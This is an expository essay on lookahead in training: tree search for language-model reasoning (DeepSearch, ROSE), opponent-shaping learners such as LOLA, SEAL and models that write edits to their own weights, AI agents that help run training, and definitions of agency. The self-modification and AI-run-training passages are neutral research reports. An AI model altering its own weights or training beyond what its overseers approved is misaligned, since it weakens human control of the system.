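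DeepSeek prompted its model to divide each answer into marked reasoning steps, so that a Monte Carlo tree search could branch between them. A pretrained value model scored the partial answers to guide the search. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that search can improve answers when a pretrained value model guides it, but that steadily improving the model by repeating the cycle "remains a significant challenge".

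### Two obstacles

One obstacle is the number of possible continuations. A chess position has around thirty legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means about 900 positions. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so looking two tokens ahead means about ten billion continuations. DeepSeek therefore limited how many continuations the search could try from each node, and found that the model could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. If the step that a solution needs has a 5% chance of appearing in each continuation, and the limit is eight, the step will be missing from the tree 66% of the time, however long the search runs. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, eventually tries every legal move.

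The other obstacle is the value model. It guides every step of the search, so its mistakes affect which answers the language model learns from. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could judge partial answers finely enough. It also had trouble with a process reward model, a network that scores individual reasoning steps, because it was hard to define where a step begins and ends, and harder to decide whether a step was right.

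### How the tree grows

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, September 2025) nonetheless put tree search into training, using much larger steps and no value model. Each node is a stretch of 256 tokens, roughly a paragraph of reasoning. The model writes eight candidate continuations for each node that the search expands, and the tree can be 64 nodes deep, so a single path can contain up to 16,384 tokens. When Wu and colleagues tried other node lengths, longer nodes gave a narrower tree that was less likely to contain a correct solution, and shorter ones made the model reprocess the earlier text more often.

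The search extends the tree until it has complete answers, and a program compares these with the known solution. A correct answer scores +1, and a wrong or unfinished one scores −1. If every answer is wrong, the search keeps the one the model wrote with the most confidence, as an example of what to avoid.

DeepSearch chooses among sibling nodes with a formula similar to AlphaZero's. To decide where to search next, however, it doesn't start again from the root but compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree at once. The score of a node $s$ at depth $d$ is

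$$F(s)=0.4\,\tanh\big(Q_{\text{parent}}(s)\big)+0.01\sqrt{d/64}$$

where $Q_{\text{parent}}$ is the average score of the node's parent so far. A node at depth 4 whose parent averages −0.1 scores about −0.04. One at depth 36 whose parent averages −0.5 scores about −0.18, so the search expands the first. The depth term can't exceed 0.01 and mostly breaks ties.

On 1,200 very hard problems, this rule needed about 10% fewer rounds of search than the usual walk from the root, and the average reward rose from −0.82 to −0.65. With rewards of +1 and −1, that means the success rate rose from 9% to 17.5%.

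### Credit for each step

GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, but DeepSearch gives each node its own score $q$. After a trace of $l$ nodes ends with reward $r$, node $i$ on that trace changes by

$$q_i\;\leftarrow\;q_i+\max\!\big(i/l,\;0.1\big)\,r$$

Step five of a ten-step trace therefore gains or loses 0.5, and step one only 0.1. But if a node with a negative score appears on a correct trace, the new credit replaces the old score, and if a node already has a positive score, later failures don't reduce it. Suppose step five appears on two wrong traces, then a correct one, then another wrong one. Its score goes from −0.5 to −1, then rises to +0.5 and stays there.

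DeepSearch computes the advantage by applying tanh to the scores of intermediate nodes and subtracting the average reward of the finished traces. If two of eight traces are correct, the average is −0.5. Step five of a correct trace then has an advantage of 0.46 + 0.5 = 0.96, and the last step has 1.5. Halfway through a single wrong trace, the advantage is −0.46 + 0.5 = 0.04, so the update hardly changes that step. The last step of that trace has an advantage of −0.5.

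This assigns credit more finely than GRPO does, but the weights depend only on a step's position. If the model misreads the question in the first paragraph of its trace, the steps near the end still receive most of the penalty.

### Storing solutions

Tree search takes a lot of compute, and generating text accounts for more than 99% of its running time. Wu and colleagues therefore search only on problems that the model can't yet solve. The model attempts each problem four times, and training keeps those with a success rate below 25%, meaning the problems it failed all four times.

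When the search finds a correct solution but the model still fails the problem after training on it, DeepSearch stores the solution. In the next round, it trains the model on the stored solution and fresh attempts instead of building another tree. A model trained with GRPO would often learn nothing from such problems. The first round began with 13,658 hard problems and no stored solutions. By the fifth, 8,723 remained, and DeepSearch had stored solutions for a third of them.

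### What the search added

Wu and colleagues started from an Nvidia model with 1.5 billion weights that had already received 3,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared DeepSearch with further training of the same model using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and scored both by average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
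| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| DAPO, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| DAPO, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
| DAPO, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

The paper's headline figure of 5.7 times fewer GPU hours compares DeepSearch with the longest DAPO run. But the 785-step DAPO run scored slightly higher than the longest one, and DeepSearch used only 2.4 times fewer GPU hours than that shorter run. Ordinary training had stopped helping, so the ratio depends mainly on how long the researchers continued it. The comparison at equal compute is more informative, and it shows a gain of about 1.2 points for DeepSearch. Nearly 80% of DeepSearch's improvement over the starting model comes from three contests with a total of only 100 problems.

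Adding a tree alone lowered the score, with a basic version of DeepSearch reaching 60.27%, below the starting model. A better rule for passing scores back through the tree raised it to 61.38%, with every step of a trace still getting the same credit. Giving each step separate credit raised it to 61.85%, and the remaining changes brought it to 62.95%. When DeepSearch trained on a random wrong trace instead of the most confident one, it reached 62.09%, about the same as the best DAPO run. Much of the gain therefore depends on how the method uses failed searches, as well as on the solutions it finds.

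### Branching where the model is unsure

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*, measure how much each part of a trace contributed. In their method, ROSE, the model writes a complete trace, then writes a different continuation from the point where it was most uncertain. It repeats this until it has eight traces for the question, but half the time it starts a new trace from the beginning instead, to keep the search from becoming too narrow.

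Uncertainty about the next token can be misleading, because a model may give "can" and "need" similar probabilities and then continue with the same argument either way. ROSE therefore multiplies the uncertainty by a measure of how much the likely tokens differ in meaning. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that neither measure captures what matters, which is whether the options lead to different rewards.

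The value of a branching point is the share of traces through it that end correctly, and a segment's advantage is the value at its end minus the value at its start. Suppose two of eight traces are correct and both pass through a branching point that four traces share. The value rises from 0.25 at the question to 0.5 at that point, so the shared opening gets +0.25, even in the two traces that later fail. After the branch, the correct continuations get +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. A correct trace's segments add up to 0.75, which is its reward minus the group average. The tree has divided up the usual advantage without changing its total. (ROSE then reduces the advantage of correct traces that are longer than necessary.)

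Zhao and colleagues measured pass@8 on four mathematics benchmarks. With an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, ROSE averaged 55.8%, compared with 49.6% for GRPO and 51.1% for the best of the five alternatives. With two smaller models, it led the best alternative by just under 3 points. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use each method's best score on each test during training. Some leads also represent few problems, since 6.7 points on a 30-problem contest is two problems.

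Here too, the tree alone did not help. With random branching points, the 8-billion-weight model scored 49.0%, slightly below GRPO. With ROSE's branching but GRPO's uniform credit, it scored 52.3%. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) also found that where the tree branches matters. The most uncertain tokens tend to cluster in one passage, so its method branches at the start of the most uncertain sentences. On a fixed budget, this found a correct answer to 17.3% of problems, compared with 12.0% when branching at uncertain tokens and 10.0% at random points.

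### Search in training and search in use

More recent results suggest that language models gain more from search while answering than from search during training. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models in two ways, with DAPO and with standard tree search, and tested them on five mathematics contests. Without search during the test, the tree-trained models scored 22.3% and 53.3%, compared with 21.6% and 52.0% for the DAPO models. Letting the DAPO models search during the test raised their scores to 27.5% and 59.7%.

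Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the visit counts. In a tree of text, two branches may make the same substitution in different words. The search counts them separately, so it keeps exploring an idea it has already tried. For a simplified tree, they prove that if every inferior approach appears in $m$ wordings, exploring them eventually takes $m$ times as much effort. To address this, they use the model's internal activity to estimate how familiar a piece of reasoning is. Training with this estimate raised the scores without search to 24.3% and 54.0%.

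### Copying the search or crediting the trace

AlphaZero's network learns to reproduce the search's visit counts, but DeepSearch doesn't train on visit counts. Its tree search finds traces and assigns credit to their steps, and the update is a policy gradient on text that the model wrote. *PriorZero* (2026) describes a closer copy of AlphaZero, which would train the model to imitate the text that the search selected, possibly weighted by visits. It warns that this could train the model to imitate a poor early search, with nothing to limit how much the model changes.

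How much the search's lookahead affects the update depends on how the method assigns credit. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a program chooses where to branch without using information about what follows, and gives each of three continuations from a branching point a third of the weight, the expected update is exactly the ordinary policy gradient. The tree can make the estimate less noisy, but on average it moves the policy in the same direction as separate traces would.

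That changes if the program chooses its branching points after seeing results, or credits the steps before a branch with the best continuation it found instead of the average. In the one-player game from the AlphaZero section, an untrained policy that goes right picks −3 as often as +2, so average credit teaches it to avoid going right. Best-continuation credit makes going right worth +2 as soon as the search has found the +2, even if the policy can't yet choose it reliably. In five simulated robot-control tasks, Lu and colleagues' guided search improved on PPO's final reward by an average of 8% with average credit and 19% with best-continuation credit. DeepSearch's rule that later failures can't cancel a success has a similar effect.

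DeepSearch's update uses some lookahead, but less than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's target covers every legal move, whereas DeepSearch assigns credit only to continuations the model has written, a tiny fraction of those possible. DeepSearch also has no value network, so it has to write a solution to the end and check it against an answer that people supplied. Its only forecast is that a node will do about as well as its parent has.

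In both programs, the lookahead concerns the task. Wu and colleagues trained on confident mistakes because they expected the model to learn most from them, and their comparison with random mistakes supports that expectation. But no component of DeepSearch predicts what the model will learn from a trace.

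## Training processes that predict the effects of their own updates

DeepSearch compares many continuations of an answer, but when it changes the weights, it just takes the next gradient step. Before changing the weights, a few other methods compare several possible updates or calculate what an update will lead to.

### Optimisation as a game

*A Planning-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach to Numerical Optimization*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies AlphaGo's method to finding a function's lowest point. Here, a position consists of the current point and the function's value and gradient there, and a move is a step with a direction and a size. From a fixed collection of past optimisation runs, a policy network learns which steps to propose and a value network learns to judge positions. Monte Carlo tree search then uses both networks, without further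 training, to choose steps on new problems.

The training problems were Rosenbrock functions, a standard test for optimisers. The best-known one is

$$f(x,y)=(1-x)^2+100\,(y-x^2)^2$$

Its lowest value is 0, at the point (1, 1), which lies in a long, narrow, curved valley. Gradient descent reaches the valley floor quickly but then moves along it slowly, because any long step goes up the side of the valley.

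Suppose the optimiser is on the floor at $x=-0.5$, $y=0.25$, where $f$ is 2.25, and each step may change either $x$ or $y$ by up to 0.1. The best single step raises $x$ by about 0.016, which lowers $f$ to 2.23, and the best step after that lowers it to 2.20. A planner that looks two steps ahead raises $x$ by the full 0.1 instead. This increases $f$ to 2.77, but the planner chooses it because it predicts that lowering $y$ by 0.09 will then bring it back to the floor, where $f$ is 1.96.

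On a varied set of problems outside the training family, the method converged reliably, with efficiency that the paper describes as "competitive or improved". This is a fairly pure form of lookahead over updates, although the search doesn't choose how its own two networks learn. The setting is also very different from training a large network. The planner can calculate $f$ at any point, whereas someone training a network would have to carry out each imagined step on a copy of the weights and estimate the benefit from a noisy sample of data. If each simulation takes as much compute as a real step, a search with 100 simulations multiplies the compute needed for training by about a hundred. In a different optimisation setting, *Non-Archimedean Polydisc Spaces and Applications to Optimisation* (2026) found that tree search performed best of the optimisers it compared but was by far the most computationally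 demanding.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Policy Optimization* (Ma et al., 2019) had already tried searching over a policy's weights. Its tree consists of trajectories through the space of policies, where each step is a random mutation of the weights. The method did better than common gradient-based and genetic algorithms on tasks with sparse or deceptive rewards. In such tasks the local slope gives no direction or points the wrong way, so looking past the next step should help.

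### Learning that anticipates an opponent's learning

When two programs learn by playing each other, each one's updates change the task the other faces. Ordinary policy-gradient methods treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that builds the opponent's next update into the learner's own update rule.

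Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two players' expected returns, which depend on both players' weights. With one weight each, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, an ordinary player two would change its weight by $\eta\,\partial V_2/\partial\theta_2$, where $\eta$ is its step size. A LOLA player one tries to increase its return after this change, which for small steps is approximately

$$V_1+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}$$

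It therefore needs to know how its own weight affects the opponent's update. This gives the rule

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\delta\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}$$

where $\delta$ is player one's step size. The first two terms are ordinary gradient ascent. In the last term, the second derivative measures how a change in $\theta_1$ would alter the opponent's update, and $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$ measures how much player one would gain from that. (Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, which comes from the fact that this gain also depends on $\theta_1$.)

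The prisoner's dilemma shows what the last term does. Each player can cooperate or defect. Both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Take a simplified version in which player two moves first and cooperates with probability $q$. Player one always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation with probability $p$. The expected returns are

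$$V_1=q(2-p)-2,\qquad V_2=q(2p-1)-2$$

Player one does better in the short run by lowering $p$, since it loses a point by returning a favour. But player two gains from cooperating only if $p$ is above one half. If both probabilities start at 0.5, player one's return is −1.25 and the ordinary gradient for $p$ is −0.5. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, LOLA adds 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5, which makes the gradient +1.0.

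| Player one's update rule | New $p$ | Return before player two's update | New $q$ | Return after player two's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.45 | −1.23 | 0.45 | −1.30 |
| LOLA | 0.60 | −1.30 | 0.60 | −1.16 |

LOLA's step at first leaves player one worse off than the ordinary step would, but it makes up for that loss one update later, after player two has learned from it.

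In the actual experiment, both players moved at the same time and the game went on indefinitely. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, which indicates almost constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. They usually learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, without being programmed to. The LOLA rule differs from the ordinary rule only in its last term, so this comparison isolates the effect of the lookahead unusually well.

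LOLA also helps when only one player uses it. In a separate set of games, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −1.54, while two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.99 each. Shaping its opponent raised the LOLA learner's score, and the opponent also scored higher than it would have against another ordinary learner.

Foerster and colleagues also tested neural networks that collected coloured coins on a grid. A player earned a point for any coin, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost two points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour. The formula requires the opponent's weights, and when the learners had to estimate these from the opponent's behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

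### How far the anticipation reaches

LOLA forecasts only a single update, and it assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA learners play each other, this assumption is wrong for both. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each learner acts as though it could shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. As a result, LOLA can move players away from stable solutions where they should stay.

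A more accurate assumption about the opponent doesn't necessarily improve results. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order version of LOLA, which is built on the assumption that its opponent uses LOLA. Against an opponent that did, it scored −1.17 and the opponent scored −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA learners scored −1.04 each.

Later methods account for effects further in the future but predict them less explicitly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes one called Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which treats influencing the opponent's learning as a learning problem of its own. The shaping learner can then optimise for effects that take many of the opponent's updates to appear. It learns from experience and doesn't calculate the opponent's next update. The method beat LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

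Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses, needs only a modified advantage in an otherwise ordinary policy gradient. For two players it is

$$A^*_t=A^{\text{own}}_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^{\text{own}}_k\Big)A^{\text{other}}_t$$

where $A^{\text{own}}$ and $A^{\text{other}}$ measure how much better than expected an action is for the learner and for the other player, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose an action costs the learner 0.3 and benefits the other player by 0.5, with $\beta\gamma=0.5$. If the learner has recently done well, with a discounted sum of +2, the modified advantage is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, and the update makes the generous action more likely. If the sum is −2, the result is −0.8. The learner comes to return favours and withhold them after bad treatment.

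This formula contains no forecast. Its inventors worked out mathematically how to influence other learners, and the program applies their result to advantages it has already estimated. The formula would still count as predictive under Douglas's footnote, which includes behaviour even when the maker did the predicting. LOLA is a clearer case of prediction because it recalculates the opponent's expected response at every step.

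LOLA comes closer to a foresighted training process than AlphaZero does because its update rule contains a term for how changing the learner's weights will affect what the opponent learns next. But LOLA doesn't predict the learner's own later updates, so in the example above it doesn't account for whether a $p$ of 0.6 is a good starting point for the next step. The researchers supply the players' payoffs and the assumption about how opponents learn.

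### Rewarding a model for the effect of its own update

SEAL does concern the learner's own updates. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, developed at MIT, in which a language model writes material for its own further training, called a self-edit. For example, the model reads an encyclopedia passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it. An inner loop trains the model on the list by gradient descent. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward for the self-edit. An outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

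In each of two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues had the 7-billion-weight model write five self-edits for each of 50 passages. They tested each self-edit in three separate training runs, kept the best one for each passage, and trained the model on those 50. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about new passages after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Material for the update | One passage | 200 passages |
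|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

For single passages, GPT-4.1's notes were nearly as useful as the trained model's own, so better notes alone could provide most of the improvement over the bare passage. The outer loop raised the score from 39.7% to 47.0%, a considerable gain for two rounds of training.

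In a second experiment, the model chose settings for its own update as well as the data. It saw a few solved examples of a visual puzzle, then decided how to vary them, how many times to train on them and what step size to use. After the outer loop, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on eight puzzles, which they had picked because a human-designed configuration could solve them.

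AlphaProof also trains on material that a language model has written, but it doesn't learn which exercises improve the network most. SEAL does learn this, by trial and error, with updating the learner as the task. The model writes a self-edit, gradient descent carries it out, a test measures how well it worked, and the outer loop reinforces the self-edits that worked best. For the outer loop, a self-edit is an action like a move in chess, and a round of fine-tuning is the game. SEAL can look like a training process with foresight, but the reward arrives only after the update.

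LOLA predicts another learner's update before it happens, whereas SEAL selects among its own updates after trying them. A model trained through SEAL's outer loop may well anticipate which notes will help, just as AlphaZero's raw network recognises good moves without searching, but the experiments measure only whether the notes work.

The outer loop doesn't predict the effects of its own updates either. A self-edit's usefulness depends on the current weights, which the outer update is about to change. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge this, and generate fresh self-edits in each round because old rewards go out of date. But they calculate the outer update as though the reward didn't depend on the weights. LOLA's extra term accounts for this general kind of dependence.

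SEAL's reward has a short horizon. It covers only the passage at hand, so a self-edit can be rewarded even if it damages older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, with a new self-edit and update for each, and retested it on the earlier passages after every update. Its performance on them gradually declined, though it never collapsed. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising such damage in the reward. That would make the damage rarer, but the loop could still measure it only after making the update that caused it.

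Trying out real updates is also slow. Each test of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round needs 750 tests, which take about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Checking the answer to a math problem takes almost no time by comparison.

### Testing a change before keeping it

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could be any program by which a system modifies itself, although SEAL and the paper's own experiments allow only training data and settings. In two papers from November 2026, a model writes changes to its weights directly, without gradient descent.

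In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights analyzes its right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and writes a program that changes some of its weights. Eight independent sessions each produce one candidate edit. A fixed test on 500 problems that the model never sees compares each candidate with the current model, and the best candidate takes effect if it outperforms the current model. The edited model then writes the next round of candidates.

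Over five rounds, accuracy on this test rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The last round brought no improvement, and the third gained only 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. Picking the best of eight on the same problems every time also favours candidates that scored well by chance. On 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose less, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026), the model does more of the testing itself. During a session it can compare the edited and unedited versions on practice problems, revise the edit, and then submit or withdraw it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions under a stricter procedure that adds a check on reserved problems. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. Some of the gain came from problems that the original model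 never finished answering. On one problem, it had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space.

Smaller models from the same family couldn't do this. One with 9 billion weights ran 18 tests of its edits but didn't act on the results, and it submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to zero.

Whether such tests count as prediction depends partly on when they happen. A chess program predicts the result of a move by making it on a copy of the board. Testing an edit on a copy of the weights is similar, as long as the system can still choose a different edit. AlphaGo Zero used matches between networks only to accept or reject a finished change. In these newer methods, the model proposes several changes, gives reasons for them, and gets an estimate of what each would do. One of them may then take effect. This is much closer to planning over updates than anything in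 AlphaZero.

But the methods look only one edit ahead. Zhang and Li accept whichever candidate immediately scores highest, so they would always reject an edit that temporarily lowered accuracy but made a better edit possible, like the long first step in the Rosenbrock valley. They don't score candidates on how well the edited model would write further edits. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, every session starts from the original weights, so the edits don't build on one another. People also chose the mathematics problems and the rule for accepting an edit.

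### AI agents that help run training

A training run involves many decisions that no update rule makes, such as when to start, whether something has gone wrong and whether to continue. AI agents, here language models that can use tools and carry out tasks over several hours, now do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

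The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, compared with 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that monitors a run might see the error start to climb, expect further updates to make it worse, and recommend going back to an earlier copy of the weights with a smaller step size. The agent would then be predicting the effects of updates in time to change them, and its prediction could cover thousands of steps. The 79% figure doesn't measure how often agents make such predictions, because monitoring also includes noticing that a machine has crashed.

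The rising success rates are also hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

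These agents differ from the other cases in this section because they can use general knowledge to make decisions about training. LOLA can only apply its formula, and SEAL's outer loop can only reinforce what scored well. An agent could in principle compare training for another week with changing the data. A model may also reason about its own training.

The main ideas behind new models still come mostly from people. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher interviewed had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer.

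## How definitions of agency classify these loops

Engineers call the language models that help run training "agents". Whether a whole training loop also counts as one depends on the definition, and some definitions don't require prediction. The table compares the main cases, with REINFORCE as a baseline.

| Loop | What the lookahead predicts | Who set the standard | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
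| REINFORCE | Nothing, apart from any baseline's estimate of the return | Engineers, through the reward | Nothing to remove |
| Dyna in the maze | The next square and reward | Sutton and Barto, by rewarding the goal | Learning takes about 25 runs instead of three |
| AlphaZero | Positions on the board and the winner | People, through the rules of the game | AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 Elo points in play, but one-step training does well in Connect Four and small Hex |
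| MuZero | Rewards, values and its own later moves | People, through the rules or the game score | With one-step lookahead in training, the policy's median score falls from 90 to 47 |
| Dreamer | Situations and rewards in a learned model | Engineers choose the reward, and the model estimates when it arrives | After imitation alone, Dreamer 4 succeeds less often |
| AlphaProof | What a tactic leaves to prove, and how many steps remain | People, by writing the theorem in Lean | Unknown, though later provers do without tree search |
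| Reasoning traces (R1-Zero) | Results of steps in the problem, if the trace really plans | People, through answers and test cases | In Countdown, a small model stalls near 30% instead of reaching about 60% |
| DeepSearch | How well a continuation will do | People, through known answers | Accuracy falls by about 1.2 points at equal compute |
| LOLA | The opponent's next update | Researchers, through the payoffs | Average payoff per round falls from −1.06 to −1.98 |
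| SEAL | Nothing before the update, whose effect a test measures afterwards | People, through questions about the passage | Without the outer loop, accuracy falls from 47.0% to 39.7% |
| Self-edits (Zhang and Li) | The effect of one edit, tried on a copy | Researchers, through a fixed test | Unknown |

People set the standard in every row. Only LOLA and the self-edits estimate what a weight change will do before it takes effect.

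### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm is an agent if it would change its prices when its customers became more sensitive to them.

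Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It also changes direction if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips. The experimenter can then make whether the mouse gets the cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

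Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces, because most reinforcement learning policies would change only if someone retrained them. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when the process that created it is included.

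Plain REINFORCE already passes this test. Suppose that in the two-move position move one loses, move two wins, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected shift in the logits, at a step size of 1, is

$$0.8\,(-1)(0.2,\,-0.2)+0.2\,(+1)(-0.8,\,0.8)=(-0.32,\,+0.32)$$

so training makes move two more likely. If the rules change so that move one wins and move two loses, both rewards change sign and training favours move one. The rule adapts to what the moves lead to without predicting it. AlphaZero would adapt too, probably after fewer games, but the test doesn't measure speed. Kenton and colleagues compare the policies that a system settles on after it has finished learning, so it makes no difference whether it got there by search or by trial and error.

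Search can let a system adapt to a changed reward after training ends. In the one-player game from the AlphaZero section, going left gives a reward of 1, and going right leads to a choice between −3 and +2. A trained policy goes right. If someone changes the +2 to 0, the frozen policy still goes right, but a tree search with the same weights and the new rules finds that left is now better. A frozen planner can therefore pass the test if someone updates its model. MuZero's learned model would be frozen along with its policy, so its search would keep predicting the old reward.

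The method can also find two agents in one loop. In a simplified system with an actor and a critic, like Dreamer's, Kenton and colleagues describe the critic as trying to match the real reward and the actor as following the critic's advice. If an action's result changes, the critic adapts to the new result and the actor adapts to the critic. A diagram that treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic shows a single agent that is trying to influence it.

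The formal procedure makes an error in a situation that resembles LOLA's. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which each player's action affects only the other player's payoff, so a player can gain only by adopting a policy to which the other will adapt. They assume that agents don't influence each other in this way, and in this game their procedure misclassifies one player's decision as a chance event. They leave open which agents would learn to use such influence. LOLA's extra term calculates the gain from it.

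### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, bases agency on a system's history. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent must learn to connect a behaviour with an internal state that indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets has done this. So has AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs, but Butlin doesn't think AlexNet is an agent. The label it gives one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, so it can't use a label as a means to anything later. By contrast, a program that learns Atari games can give up points now to reach a part of the game where it will score more.

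Butlin therefore requires a learning process that responds to instrumental value, meaning what an output makes possible later. This doesn't require search. One method he accepts records the total reward that followed each action and then favours the actions with the highest averages, and REINFORCE uses much the same information. Planning alone isn't enough. A program that computes the best policy from a model its programmers supplied is not an agent on this view, because it hasn't learned anything. A traditional chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules would not qualify, however far ahead it searched.

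Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen policies. In his view, a policy that can no longer learn remains an agent because its outputs still result from what it learned from the consequences of earlier outputs. But he denies agency to a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learning agent, even if the two behave identically.

AlphaZero's raw network is hard to classify because it learns its policy by copying a search. But the network also guides that search and influences which positions come up in later games, so the results of its moves affect what it learns next. The loop as a whole seems to meet Butlin's conditions. A new network trained on a file of AlphaZero's old searches would not meet them, even if it ended up with the same weights.

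R1-Zero is harder to classify because its training can be described in two ways. Butlin argues that a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. In GRPO, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and the reward depends on the whole trace, so this objection doesn't seem to apply. But one could also treat the whole trace as a single action, which gets a reward and has no effect on the next question. The task would then resemble a multi-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs, and Butlin says programs for such problems generally aren't agents.

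### Judging by behaviour alone

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ignore both history and internal workings. They compare two explanations of what a system does. As a device, it follows a table of responses to its inputs. As an agent, it pursues a goal, possibly with some mistakes. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the two explanations give to the observed behaviour, and both were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

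$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle's next move could depend on its last move and what was in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were nearly 300 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching that balloon by chance was very unlikely.

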